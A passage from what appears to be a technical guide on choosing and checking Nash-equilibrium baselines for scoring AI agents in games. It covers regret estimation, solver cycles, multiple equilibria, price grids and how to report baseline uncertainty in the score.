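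The method can estimate regret without identifying the best deviation. The number of runs needed to tell two average payoffs apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. In one test, the two best strategies had average payoffs of 0.50 and 0.48, and the target width was 0.05, so separating them would take roughly (0.05 / 0.02)², or six times, as many runs as estimating either to within the target width. With a gap of 0.001, it would take 2,500 times as many, even though confusing the two strategies would change the regret by only 0.001.

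Computing the interval still takes many runs. Even if the runs were divided ideally between strategies, the method's margin formula implies about 41,000 runs for that test, which had 20 strategies and payoffs of 0 or 1.

Jecmen and colleagues compared their method with even sampling and with methods that try to identify the best deviation. Their method consistently produced the narrowest intervals in three synthetic problems with 20 strategies each. It also reached a width of 0.1 with the fewest simulator runs in two games based on a stock-market simulator, although they show only one run of each algorithm for these games.

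The stock-market intervals apply to clipped payoffs, not the original ones. The method requires a known limit on the noise, and the simulator sometimes produced extreme profits and losses. Jecmen and colleagues therefore set every payoff above the 75th percentile to 1 and every payoff below the 25th to 0. A deviation that gains from rare, very large profits could look unprofitable on this scale. An evaluator who clips payoffs this way has to compute the score from clipped payoffs too, or the regret and the headroom will refer to different games.

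### Deciding whether a baseline is good enough

An evaluator can combine these methods into one procedure:

1. Choose the largest acceptable error in the score and convert it into a payoff error, using the tolerance formula given earlier.
2. Convert the payoff error into a tolerance for regret where the game allows it, as two-player zero-sum games and known demand formulas do. In other games, a regret test can only expose a bad baseline.
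3. Calculate every player's regret exactly if possible. Otherwise, train several kinds of exploiter from scratch for each player, after testing them on a profile with a known regret.
4. If payoffs are noisy, measure the chosen deviations on fresh runs, or use a bootstrap or bandit interval.
5. Compare the interval for the largest regret with the tolerance.

| Interval for the largest regret | Decision |
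|---|---|
| Entirely above the tolerance | Reject the baseline and return to the solver |
| On both sides of the tolerance | Collect more runs |
| Entirely below, with every possible deviation covered | Accept the profile as an ε-equilibrium |
| Entirely below, but based on trained exploiters or a partial list of strategies | Accept provisionally, and report the search method and its budget |

In pricing games, the required regret tolerance can be too small to check by simulation. Keeping the score error to 0.01 in Lee's four-seller market requires a regret of at most about 0.000007. If profit varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, measuring a gain that small with a standard error half its size would take about 16 million runs at each of two prices.

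Testing the slope of the profit curve takes far fewer runs, because the slope shrinks only in proportion to the price error. The evaluator keeps the rivals at the baseline price and compares one seller's profit at prices slightly above and slightly below that baseline. At the true Nash price, the two profits are almost equal. If all four baseline prices are too high by 0.005, a seller earns about 0.00015 more at 0.02 below the baseline than at 0.02 above it. Measuring that difference with the same relative precision takes about 36,000 runs at each price.

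## When the solver does not converge

An evaluator who doesn't notice that a solver failed to converge may use an arbitrary point in a cycle as the baseline. Sometimes a small change to the solver fixes the problem, but some games are hard for every known method.

### Cycles in small games

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose both start with heads and take turns to choose a best response:

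1. The column player switches to tails.
2. The row player switches to tails.
3. The column player switches back to heads.
4. The row player switches back to heads, and the cycle starts again.

In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose each side of the coin half the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0. A solver that tries only pure strategies never finds this equilibrium, and any pair of strategies it stops at gives the row player a payoff of 1 or −1.

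A cycle can also occur in a game with pure equilibria. In Bach or Stravinsky, suppose the row player starts at Bach and the column player at Stravinsky. If both respond at the same time, each switches to the other's concert, and they miss each other in every round. They would meet immediately if only one of them switched.

### Quantity competition with two, three and four firms

In Cournot's model, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 130 minus total output (but never below zero) and each unit costs 10 to make. If a firm's rivals produce R in total, its best response is to produce (120 − R) / 2, or nothing if that is negative. With n firms, each produces 120 / (n + 1) at equilibrium.

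The table shows each firm's output when all firms start one unit above equilibrium and update simultaneously.

| Round | Two firms (equilibrium 40) | Three firms (equilibrium 30) | Four firms (equilibrium 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 31 | 25 |
| 1 | 39.5 | 29 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 40.25 | 31 | 26.25 |
| 3 | 39.88 | 29 | 20.63 |
| 4 | 40.06 | 31 | 29.06 |
| 9 | 40.00 | 29 | 0 |
| 10 | 40.00 | 31 | 60 |
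| 11 | 40.00 | 29 | 0 |

If each of n firms produces one unit too much, each firm's rivals together produce n − 1 units too much, so its best response is to produce (n − 1) / 2 units less than the equilibrium amount. Each round therefore multiplies the error by −(n − 1) / 2, which is −0.5 with two firms, −1 with three and −1.5 with four. This result is usually credited to Theocharis, who published it around 1960, but Palander had presented most of the argument in 1936. *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, by Cánovas, Puu and Ruíz, shows that the factor applies only to the error in total output. Differences between firms halve every round, however many firms there are.

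The four-firm errors stop growing once outputs reach zero. Cánovas and colleagues prove that with five or more firms and equal costs, almost every starting point leads to a cycle in which all firms produce nothing in one round and the monopoly quantity in the next. Liu, Lu and colleagues prove in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* (2024) that with linear prices, simultaneous best responses end either at an equilibrium or in a two-round cycle, even if costs differ. A solver can therefore detect the cycle by checking whether the outputs match those of two rounds earlier but not those of the previous round.

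In the same market, the outputs converge to the equilibrium if the firms update one at a time. When the four firms start from 25 each, the first cuts its output to 22.5, and the second then cuts only to 23.75. The largest error is 1.5 after one pass through the firms, 0.41 after two and 0.18 after three. Liu and colleagues point out that this market is a potential game, meaning that a single function of all the outputs changes by the same amount as the profit of any firm that moves alone. Each such move raises the function, which reaches its maximum at the equilibrium. The divergence therefore comes from the solver moving all the firms at once, which makes them overshoot, and not from the market itself.

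### Games that are hard for every solver

Every game with a finite payoff table has a Nash equilibrium, but finding one can take an extremely long time. The problem belongs to a class called PPAD, which contains search problems that always have a solution but may require following a very long path to reach it. Even with two players, finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in the class, and most experts believe that no algorithm can always find one in polynomial time.

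Accepting an approximate equilibrium reduces the computation only to a degree. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proves that, if a standard conjecture about PPAD holds, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes more than polynomial time for some fixed ε, even in two-player games. An older method searches through strategies that mix only a few actions, and takes roughly N^(log N / ε²) time for N actions per player. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) shows that under two conjectures no algorithm can do much better as ε shrinks. Halving ε quadruples the exponent, so a search of a million steps could become one of 10²⁴.

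*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI preprint that reports a proof of one of these two conjectures. The other, the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, remains open. In other 2026 preprints, OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude claim to refute the general version of that hypothesis, but the PPAD version already allows for the speedups they report.

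With payoffs between 0 and 1, the best polynomial-time algorithms guarantee an ε of about 0.31 for two players and 0.5 for three, which is far too large for a baseline. Deng and colleagues show that, under the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, there is no single ε below 1 that polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee for every number of players.

These results concern the hardest games of each size. Li and colleagues note in their survey of Nash algorithms that two-player games with random payoffs are usually solvable in polynomial time. If a solver fails on a ten-by-ten payoff table, an evaluator should try an exact method before concluding that the game is hard.

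Finding an equilibrium can also be PPAD-hard, even when a fixed positive regret is allowed, if firms compete on quantity in several markets and the cost of supplying one market depends on sales in the others. *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* (Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi, 2026) classifies such games by the highest power in the demand formula.

| Highest power in the demand formula | Up to two firms per market | Up to three | Four or more allowed |
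|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| 4 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Hard |
| 5 | Polynomial time | Hard | Hard |
| 6 or more | Hard | Hard | Hard |

If each firm's cost depends only on its total output, every case becomes solvable in polynomial time. The four-firm market above has linear demand, so it is an easy game to solve, even though a simple solver does not converge on it.

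### A game that defeats a whole class of update rules

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) prove a different kind of limit in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*. They study update rules that calculate the next strategies from the current ones, continuously and without randomness or memory. In the following game, every such rule has starting points from which play never settles at an equilibrium.

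| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The equilibria of this game form a closed loop in the space of mixed strategies. That space has no holes, so bringing every starting point to the loop would be like shrinking a solid ball onto a ring without tearing it, which is impossible. The ε-equilibria form a thicker ring, and the same obstacle remains for ε up to about 0.09 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. Small changes to the payoffs don't remove the obstacle, so it also affects a range of similar games.

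The theorem doesn't rule out finding an equilibrium by other means. A search of the nine cells finds six pure equilibria, with joint payoffs from −1 to 2. The proof also doesn't cover solvers that use randomness or memory, such as CFR with its running totals. For games without this kind of degeneracy, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that always converges, but it moves straight towards an equilibrium that the analyst must already know.

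### Remedies that still lead to an equilibrium

Damping the solver's updates, changing their order or restarting it doesn't change what the score means. If the solver then converges and a regret check confirms the result, a score of zero still corresponds to equilibrium play.

If damping moves each firm in the quantity market only a fraction λ of the way to its best response, each round multiplies the error in total output by 1 − λ(n + 1) / 2, so the error shrinks if λ is below 4 / (n + 1). That limit is 0.8 with four firms and 0.36 with ten. With four firms starting from 25 each, λ = 0.4 gives the exact equilibrium in one round. As shown earlier, too small a λ can make a solver stop too soon.

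The update order matters most in games with more than two players. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, studied games with randomly drawn payoffs. When players take turns in a fixed order, the chance of reaching a pure equilibrium falls to zero as the game grows, but when a random player moves each time, the solver nearly always finds a pure equilibrium if there is one. Only about 63 per cent of large random games have one, so any solver that looks only for pure strategies will fail on the rest.

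Heinrich and colleagues found that the order in which players update their actions makes no difference in two-player games. If each player has 100 actions, best responses reach a pure equilibrium in only about one random game in six. Solvers that let players switch to any action that improves their payoff, instead of always the best one, are more reliable. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025) cites earlier work showing that these solvers reliably converge when a pure equilibrium exists.

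Restarts help when only some starting points fail, but not with simultaneous updates in the four-firm market, where any error in total output grows. In games with several equilibria, restarts may also converge to different baselines (see the next section).

### Substitute baselines

If no remedy works, using some summary of the failed run as the baseline can produce misleading scores. The quantity markets illustrate this because their true baselines are known. Equilibrium profit per firm is 900 with three firms and 576 with four, while the highest joint profit gives each firm 1,200 and 900 respectively. The table shows the score that firms playing exactly the equilibrium would get, which should be 0.

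| Baseline taken from the failed run | Three firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Last round, if output is high | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Last round, if output is low | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| Profit at the average output of the cycle | 0 | 0.64 |
| Average profit over the cycle | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Round with the lowest regret | 0.17 or −0.23 | 0.19 |

Accepting the solver's last round as the reference equilibrium makes the score depend on the iteration limit. With three firms, raising the limit from 1,000 to 1,001 rounds changes the score from 0.17 to −0.23, so the same behaviour looks like collusion under the first limit and unusually fierce competition under the second.

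Choosing the round with the lowest regret at least gives an ε-equilibrium with a known ε. In the four-firm run, however, every later round has higher regret than the starting point, so the baseline is just the analyst's initial guess. Its regret is 6.25, or 2 per cent of the headroom, but its profit is too low by 23 per cent of the headroom.

Averaging the strategies over the cycle gives the exact equilibrium in matching pennies and in the three-firm market. With four firms it gives an output of 30 instead of 24, because output cannot go below zero and this distorts the cycle. Averaging the payoffs can be much worse. In the Bach or Stravinsky cycle the players never meet, so their average joint payoff is 0, lower than at any equilibrium. With that baseline, players at the mixed equilibrium would score 0.48 instead of 0.

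Averaging the joint record of play can also change the solution concept. CFR's record approaches only a coarse correlated equilibrium, which lets players coordinate through a shared signal, so a score of 0 no longer represents independent self-interested play. In the earlier example where both players alternate between Bach and Stravinsky together, this baseline is 5, which leaves no room for improvement. The record of a best-response cycle may not even be a coarse correlated equilibrium. In the cycle where the players always miss each other, either could gain 1.5 per round by always choosing their preferred concert.

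Coarse correlated equilibria are more useful for setting limits on the baseline. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, and for a payoff table of moderate size, a linear program can find the lowest and highest joint payoffs among them. The true baseline must lie between these two values, even if every Nash solver fails. In Bach or Stravinsky, the limits are 2.4 and 5, which are also the lowest and highest Nash payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, the two limits are equal because mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium. In other games, the limits may be too far apart to give a useful score.

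### The bias from dropping games

Evaluators can also leave out the games their solver fails on. This biases the average if models behave differently in those games, and they probably do, because solvers tend to fail on particular kinds of game. For example, a best-response solver fails on every game that has only mixed equilibria.

In this invented example, a benchmark has 100 games. The solver converges in all 70 games with a pure equilibrium but fails in 24 of the 30 games that have only mixed equilibria. Each model scores the same in every game of a given type.

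| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the 70 games with a pure equilibrium | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Score in the 30 games with only mixed equilibria | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Mean over all 100 games | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Mean over the 76 games that remain | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Dropping the games on which the solver failed puts X ahead, although Y has the higher average on the full benchmark. The comparison is fair for the 76 remaining games, since both models played all of them, but those games are not representative of the full benchmark.

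Filling in the missing scores doesn't necessarily help. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) describes replacing missing results with the worst possible value, a chance-level value or the mean of the successful runs. In this example, giving both models any single value would leave X ahead, because it would erase Y's lead in the failed games. A better option is to try another solver on those games and, if that fails too, report the raw payoffs. Y earns more than X in all 24 games, and an evaluator can see this without a baseline.

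Researchers in other fields often fail to report such omissions. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 482 simulation studies and found that only 23 per cent mentioned failed or missing results, and only 19 per cent reported how often they occurred. The consequences can last for decades. A widely used rule for choosing sample sizes in medical research, "ten events per variable", came from a 1996 simulation study, and later work showed that the study's findings depended on how the researchers had handled runs that didn't converge.

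### What to record

Pawel and colleagues recommend reporting failures even when there are none, since readers otherwise can't tell whether anyone checked. For computed baselines, a useful record includes:

- The share of failed runs for each solver and type of game, counting every run that reached the iteration limit as a failure.
- The largest regret when the solver stopped, in payoff units and as a share of the headroom. If the four-firm run stops in a round with zero output, this is 3,600, or 11 times the headroom.
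- The lowest and highest baseline payoffs over all restarts, with failed runs listed separately.
- The remedy used for each failed game, and whether the evaluator chose it before seeing the models' scores.
- The models' raw payoffs in every game left out of the average.

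## Several equilibria: which one becomes the zero point

A game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so a solver can converge and pass every regret check without determining which equilibrium should be the zero point. The robot-assignment game of Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek has three equilibria, and one of its outcomes scores above or below zero depending on which is chosen.

### Three equilibria in the robot game

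Robots R1 and R2 each name which of them should get goal square G, and their shared payoff is minus the number of steps needed. R1 is 3 steps from G and 5 from the alternative, H, while R2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. The penalty is 6 steps if both claim G and 3 if neither does.

| | R2 names R1 | R2 names R2 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 names R1 | −8 | −10 |
| R1 names R2 | −11 | −5 |

Agreeing on either robot is a pure equilibrium, because a robot that switches alone turns −8 or −5 into −10 or −11. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each robot is indifferent between its two answers. Let p be the probability that R1 names itself and q the probability that R2 names R1:

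- R1 is indifferent if −8q − 10(1 − q) = −11q − 5(1 − q), so q = 5/8.
- R2 is indifferent if −8p − 11(1 − p) = −10p − 5(1 − p), so p = 3/4.

The expected payoff is then −8 × 5/8 − 10 × 3/8 = −8.75. The robots agree only 56 per cent of the time, mostly on R1, the less suitable robot.

On the two-sided score, which uses a different denominator on each side of zero, the three baselines give:

| Outcome | Baseline −8.75 | Baseline −8 | Baseline −5 |
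|---|---|---|---|
| Both name R2 (−5) | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| Both name R1 (−8) | 0.20 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Both claim G (−10) | −0.56 | −0.67 | −0.83 |
| Neither claims G (−11) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

For the outcome −8, the three calculations are 0.75 / 3.75 = 0.20, 0 / 3 = 0, and −3 / 6 = −0.50. The paper uses the worst equilibrium, −8.75, as the baseline. If the baseline were −5, the paper's rules would drop this conflict from the average.

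### How solvers select an equilibrium

The equilibrium that the Lemke–Howson algorithm finds depends on its starting label, which is one strategy of one player. If the label is "R1 names R1", R2's best response is to name R1, R1's best response to that is also to name R1, and the algorithm stops at the −8 equilibrium. The label "R2 names R1" also leads to −8, and the other two labels lead to −5.

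No label leads to the mixed equilibrium, where the payoff is −8.75. Von Stengel (2021) explains in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* that every equilibrium of a game without ties has an index of +1 or −1, and that each path of the algorithm connects two points of opposite index. The usual starting point is artificial and has index −1, so the algorithm can only reach equilibria with index +1. The mixed equilibrium of the robot game has index −1. An evaluator who tried all four labels and took the lowest payoff would therefore set the zero point at −8.

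Restarting the algorithm from an equilibrium it has already found can lead to another one. From the equilibrium where both robots name R2, the label "R1 names R1" leads to the mixed equilibrium in two steps. But von Stengel cites a three-by-three game in which every label leads from the usual start to the same equilibrium, and the other two connect only to each other.

The equilibrium that iterated best response reaches depends on its starting point and on who moves first. If both robots start by claiming G and R1 moves first, R1 switches to naming R2, and the solver stops at −5. If R2 moves first instead, R2 switches to naming R1, and the solver stops at −8.

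The equilibrium that fictitious play reaches depends on the history it starts from. R1 names itself only if R2 has named R1 in more than 5/8 of past rounds, and R2 names R1 only if R1 has named itself in more than 3/4. A solver that starts from an assumed 50–50 history goes to the −5 equilibrium and stays there. If the assumed history has both robots naming R1 nine times out of ten, the solver stays at the −8 equilibrium.

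### Finding the worst equilibrium

Finding several equilibria doesn't prove that no worse one exists, so an evaluator who wants the worst usually has to list them all. For a two-player game without ties, von Stengel describes a simple method:

1. Choose a support for each player, with the same number of strategies in both.
2. Solve for the probabilities that make each player indifferent between the strategies in its support.
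3. Keep the result if all the probabilities are positive and no strategy outside the supports pays more.
4. Repeat for every pair of supports.

The robot game has five pairs of supports to check, a ten-by-ten table has 184,755, and a fifteen-by-fifteen table has about 155 million. Faster methods exist, but their running time also grows exponentially. The public solver that von Stengel mentions accepted tables of up to fifteen by fifteen. With three or more players, the equations are no longer linear and the task is much harder.

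Two checks can save work. A two-player game without ties has an odd number of equilibria, so an evaluator who has found only the two pure equilibria of the robot game knows that at least one is missing. The evaluator may also be able to prove that an equilibrium is the worst without listing them all. R1 can guarantee itself an expected payoff of −8.75, whatever R2 does, by naming itself with probability 3/4, so no equilibrium can give it a lower payoff.

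The zero point also depends on which equilibria are considered when choosing the worst one. In their earlier study of payoff tables, Sinishaw and colleagues considered only symmetric equilibria. The robot study allows asymmetric ones because the robots have different travel costs. Requiring both robots to use the same probabilities would have excluded the mixed equilibrium and moved the zero to −8.

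In the earlier study's team games, the researchers kept the tables small by counting how many members of each team chose each action, so two teams of three agents with three actions form a ten-by-ten table. Lemke–Howson then treats each team as a single player. A mixed equilibrium might require all three teammates to choose one action together half the time and another action together the other half. Agents who randomize independently can't do that, so a negative score for such a team may partly reflect a baseline it can't reach.

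### Tied payoffs

Ties can give a game infinitely many equilibria. Sinishaw and colleagues avoided most ties by using non-round payoffs. In the three-action team games, they also added small random amounts to stop the solver from stalling, and these amounts can determine which equilibrium it returns.

Suppose each of two players can help the other, which raises the other's payoff by 2 and leaves their own unchanged. Every combination of strategies is then an equilibrium, with joint payoffs from 0 to 4. Tiny random changes to the payoffs make each player slightly prefer helping or not helping. Even a solver that listed every equilibrium of the altered game would find the original game's worst equilibrium, in which nobody helps, for only one random draw in four.

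The choice of equilibrium can have a large effect on the score. Two agents who each help half the time have a joint payoff of 2. They score 0.5 if the baseline is 0, and 0 if the solver returns an equilibrium in which only one player helps. A regret check can't detect the problem because all these baselines have zero regret in the original game.

Von Stengel describes a fixed tie-breaking rule that replaces the random amounts with successive powers of a vanishingly small number. This makes the result reproducible, but it still selects only one equilibrium. An evaluator can find the whole range of equilibrium joint payoffs by checking the corner points of the equilibrium sets. A two-player game has a finite number of these corners, and the lowest and highest values occur at them because the joint payoff is linear in each player's strategy. The helping game has four corners, with joint payoffs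 of 0, 2, 2 and 4.

### Equilibria created by a price grid

Many pricing studies restrict sellers to a list of prices, which can create equilibria that don't exist when sellers can charge any price. If the cheapest seller gets all the customers, the only equilibrium price without such a list is the cost of the product. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of market with a list of 21 prices, from a cost of 0.10 to a monopoly price of 0.36.

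Suppose all n sellers charge k steps above cost. Each gets 1/n of the customers, for a profit proportional to k/n. A seller who undercuts by one step gets all the customers, for a profit proportional to k − 1. Undercutting therefore doesn't raise a seller's profit if k ≤ n / (n − 1). With two sellers, prices of 0, 1 and 2 steps above cost are all equilibria, and with three or more sellers only 0 and 1 are.

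In the highest two-seller equilibrium, each seller earns 10 per cent of its monopoly profit. Bichler and colleagues keep the zero point at cost and treat scores of up to 0.10 as a band of equilibrium outcomes. Language-model agents that worked from summaries and updated their prices every 25 or 50 periods left buyers with 95 per cent of the surplus. That is a score of 0.05, which is within the band and so isn't evidence of mild collusion. Agents that set a new price every period from the raw records of the last 100 periods left buyers with 15 per cent of the surplus, a score of 0.85.

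A finer price grid narrows the range of equilibrium prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that if the grid divides the interval from 0 to 1 into k steps, no equilibrium price exceeds 2/k. But even on a grid of 100 prices, profit can differ by a large factor between equilibria. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes such a grid with a unit cost of 2 and equilibrium prices of 2.0282 and 2.1291, so the profit per unit is 4.6 times as high at the second price.

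When products differ, the grid's equilibria stay close to the continuous one. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that, for two sellers with logit demand, repeatedly removing dominated prices eliminates every price more than two grid steps from the Nash price. Under linear demand, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) shows that only the two grid prices on either side of the Nash price can survive.

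Equilibria that are close together on a price grid can still produce different scores. For example, a study of the standard logit duopoly might use 15 equally spaced prices, from 10 per cent of the Nash–monopoly gap below the Nash price to 10 per cent of the gap above the monopoly price. The Nash price of 1.4729 isn't on this grid, and there are equilibria at 1.466 and 1.505. With the continuous Nash profit as the zero point, they score −0.02 and 0.12, so sellers at the higher price could appear to collude slightly even though they are playing an exact equilibrium of the game. Putting the Nash price on the grid ensures that it remains an equilibrium, and a search of all 225 price pairs shows whether there are others.

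### A repeated game with 101 equilibria

Repeating the game adds many more equilibria than a grid does. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) studies the logit duopoly with only three prices: the one-round Nash price, the monopoly price and their midpoint. Each seller chooses its price based on both sellers' prices in the previous round, so a strategy assigns a price to each of the nine possible price pairs.

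Even this small game has 101 equilibria:

| Usual outcome | Equilibria | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the Nash price | 28 | 0 |
| Both charge the middle price | 48 | 0.70 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 25 | 1 |

The count covers all discount factors (the weight that sellers give to future profits), so not all 101 are equilibria at the same time.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn classify each equilibrium by the outcome that the largest number of starting prices leads to, and they count 28 as competitive. In 27 of these, however, sellers who start at a particular collusive price stay there, and any price cut leads both to charge the Nash price forever. The same strategies can therefore score 0 or well above 0, depending on the opening prices.

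An evaluator who chose the zero point from the equilibria of this repeated game could put it anywhere from competition to full collusion. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that researchers in this field use the one-round equilibrium instead. This is reasonable because, with continuous prices and logit demand, the one-round equilibrium is unique and doesn't depend on the discount factor. But the repeated game that the agents play doesn't require this benchmark.

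### Options for choosing the baseline

The evaluator should choose a rule before seeing any scores, because the choice can decide whether the agents appear to do better or worse than equilibrium. Several rules give these results for the robot game:

| Rule | Baseline | Score of the outcome −8 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst equilibrium | −8.75 | 0.20 |
| Best equilibrium | −5 | −0.50, or omitted |
| Full range | −8.75 to −5 | −0.50 to 0.20 |
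| Lower-numbered robot gets the goal | −8 | 0 |
| Risk dominance | −5 | −0.50, or omitted |
| Strictest coarse correlated equilibrium | −7.14 | −0.22 |
| Regularized equilibrium, temperature 5 | −8.01 | 0.00 |
| Regularized equilibrium, temperature 2 | −5.84 | −0.42 |

Setting the zero point at the **worst equilibrium** allows a positive score whenever at least one equilibrium falls short of the best outcome. It is also the most lenient rule, since agents can score above zero just by playing a better equilibrium. In the payoff-table study, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, public goods games and games like Bach or Stravinsky. A positive score in the prisoner's dilemma means the agents departed from equilibrium, but in Bach or Stravinsky, two agents who choose the same concert are playing an equilibrium and score 1.

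The worst equilibrium can also depend on penalties the researchers chose. If the penalty for both robots claiming G were 12 instead of 6, the mixed equilibrium's payoff would be −9.71, and agreeing on R1 would score 0.36 instead of 0.20, even though neither robot's travel distance would change.

If the best equilibrium is the zero point, a positive score means that the agents did better than at any equilibrium. This choice suits prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, where even the best equilibrium is poor. It fails in every game where the players share one payoff. The best outcome is then always an equilibrium, so no score can be positive.

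**Full range.** Reporting the score against every equilibrium shows which conclusions depend on the choice. In the robot game, agreeing on R1 could be better or worse than equilibrium, but both robots claiming G scores between −0.83 and −0.56, which is negative in every case. However, the evaluator needs a complete list of equilibria, or at least outer limits such as those from coarse correlated equilibria. In repeated pricing games, the range can be too wide to be useful. (The next section combines this range with other errors.)

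A named selection rule gives a single baseline that others can reproduce. The robot study already includes one as a separate control, in which the lower-numbered robot gets the goal. Another is risk dominance, which in a two-by-two game picks the pure equilibrium where the product of the players' losses from switching alone is larger. In the robot game, the product is 3 × 2 = 6 if both name R1 and 5 × 6 = 30 if both name R2, so the rule picks the R2 equilibrium and sets the baseline at −5. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a reason for using this rule: players who learn independently with some noise end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

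Risk dominance is more useful in a stag hunt, where cooperation pays well but is risky. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together, a hunter who tries alone gets 0, and hunting hares always pays 3. The product of the hunters' losses from deviating alone is 1 for the stag and 9 for hares, so risk dominance selects hares. The baseline is then a joint payoff of 6, compared with a best outcome of 8. In two-by-two games with a shared payoff, risk dominance always selects the better pure equilibrium, which leaves no room to improve on the baseline.

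An evaluator could also choose the focal point, the equilibrium that stands out most to the players. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a unique focal point requires strong assumptions, including that all players judge salience in the same way. In a coordination test, this rule would also produce a zero point that already includes the ability being tested.

*Deviation Ratings* (2025) avoids choosing among Nash equilibria by using the strictest coarse correlated equilibrium, which a linear program can find. The resulting ratings are unique, but there may be more than one such equilibrium. In the helping game above, every joint distribution of play is equally strict, so the baseline could be anywhere from 0 to 4. In the robot game, if "strictest" means that players lose as much as possible by deviating, the robots get a payoff of −7.14 by following a shared signal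 that indicates R1 five times out of seven and R2 otherwise, but the robots in the study have no such signal.

A **regularized equilibrium** is an equilibrium of a game changed to reward players for spreading their probability across actions. In one common version, each action's probability is proportional to exp(expected payoff / temperature). *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) describes how play becomes uniform at high temperatures and approaches a Nash equilibrium at low ones.

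*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses regularization in NashEval, a method for ranking AI agents from people's preferences. The paper proves that the regularized equilibrium is unique and that its strategies move by at most 1/κ times the error in the payoffs, where κ measures the strength of the regularization. With the exponential formula, κ can be taken as the temperature, so at a temperature of 0.5, payoff errors of up to 0.02 change the probabilities by at most 0.04 in total.

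This guarantee applies to two-player zero-sum games, where all Nash equilibria already give the same payoff. In the robot game, the regularized equilibrium is unique at temperatures of 5 and 2, but at 0.5 there are three again, with payoffs of about −8.71, −8.05 and −5.00. An evaluator who needs a unique baseline must therefore regularize strongly, and the resulting equilibrium may be far from any Nash equilibrium.

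Listing the same action twice can also move a regularized baseline. If both robots had two wordings for R1, the baseline at a temperature of 5 would fall from −8.01 to −8.76, and the score for agreeing on R1 would rise from 0.00 to 0.20. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that redundant actions can distort entropy-based model ratings and proposed a modified entropy that is robust to them.

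Even in a zero-sum game, regularization makes the equilibrium more stable but less accurate. With K actions, a player's regret in the original game can be as high as the temperature times ln K. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.01 with ten actions, the temperature must be no higher than about 0.0043. At that temperature, the stability bound allows the strategies to move by up to 230 times the payoff error, so it guarantees almost nothing unless the payoffs are very accurate.

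## Reporting a score with the baseline's uncertainty included

Some errors in a score would vary if the evaluator repeated the work, and a confidence interval can describe them. Other errors would stay the same. For example, a solver that stops too early on a known demand formula returns the same wrong price every time, and the evaluator may know only a bound on the error. The reported interval has to include both kinds of error, but they combine in different ways.

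### Random and bounded errors

| Source of error | Kind | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Test trials | Random | Confidence interval over independent runs |
| Simulated payoffs behind the baseline | Random, but shared by every model tested | Delta method, Fieller's interval or bootstrap |
| Solver residual | Bounded, if the evaluator can convert it into a payoff range | Worst case over the range |
| Choice of equilibrium | Bounded by the lowest and highest equilibrium payoffs | Worst case over the range |
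| Missing strategies | Usually has no known bound | Describe the search; no interval covers this error |

Evaluators usually combine independent random errors in quadrature, which means taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is smaller than the plain sum because independent errors often partly cancel. If a baseline is 0.003 too high, it is too high by that amount in every trial, so the error does not cancel.

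The headroom in Lee's four-seller market is 0.1196. Suppose the 95 per cent interval for mean profit is ±0.004 and the baseline could be wrong by up to 0.003. Dividing by the headroom turns these into errors of ±0.033 and ±0.025 in a score near zero. Combining them in quadrature gives ±0.042, and adding them gives ±0.058.

If the baseline is wrong by the full 0.003, the quadrature interval contains the true score only 84 per cent of the time. With a hundred times as many test runs, this coverage falls to 55 per cent, because the interval shrinks while the baseline error stays the same. For an interval that ignores the baseline error, the same increase in runs reduces coverage from 69 per cent to almost zero. The plain sum gives coverage of at least 95 per cent wherever the baseline lies in its range. The regret bound of Lanier and colleagues also adds the full solver residual to the effect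 of payoff errors.

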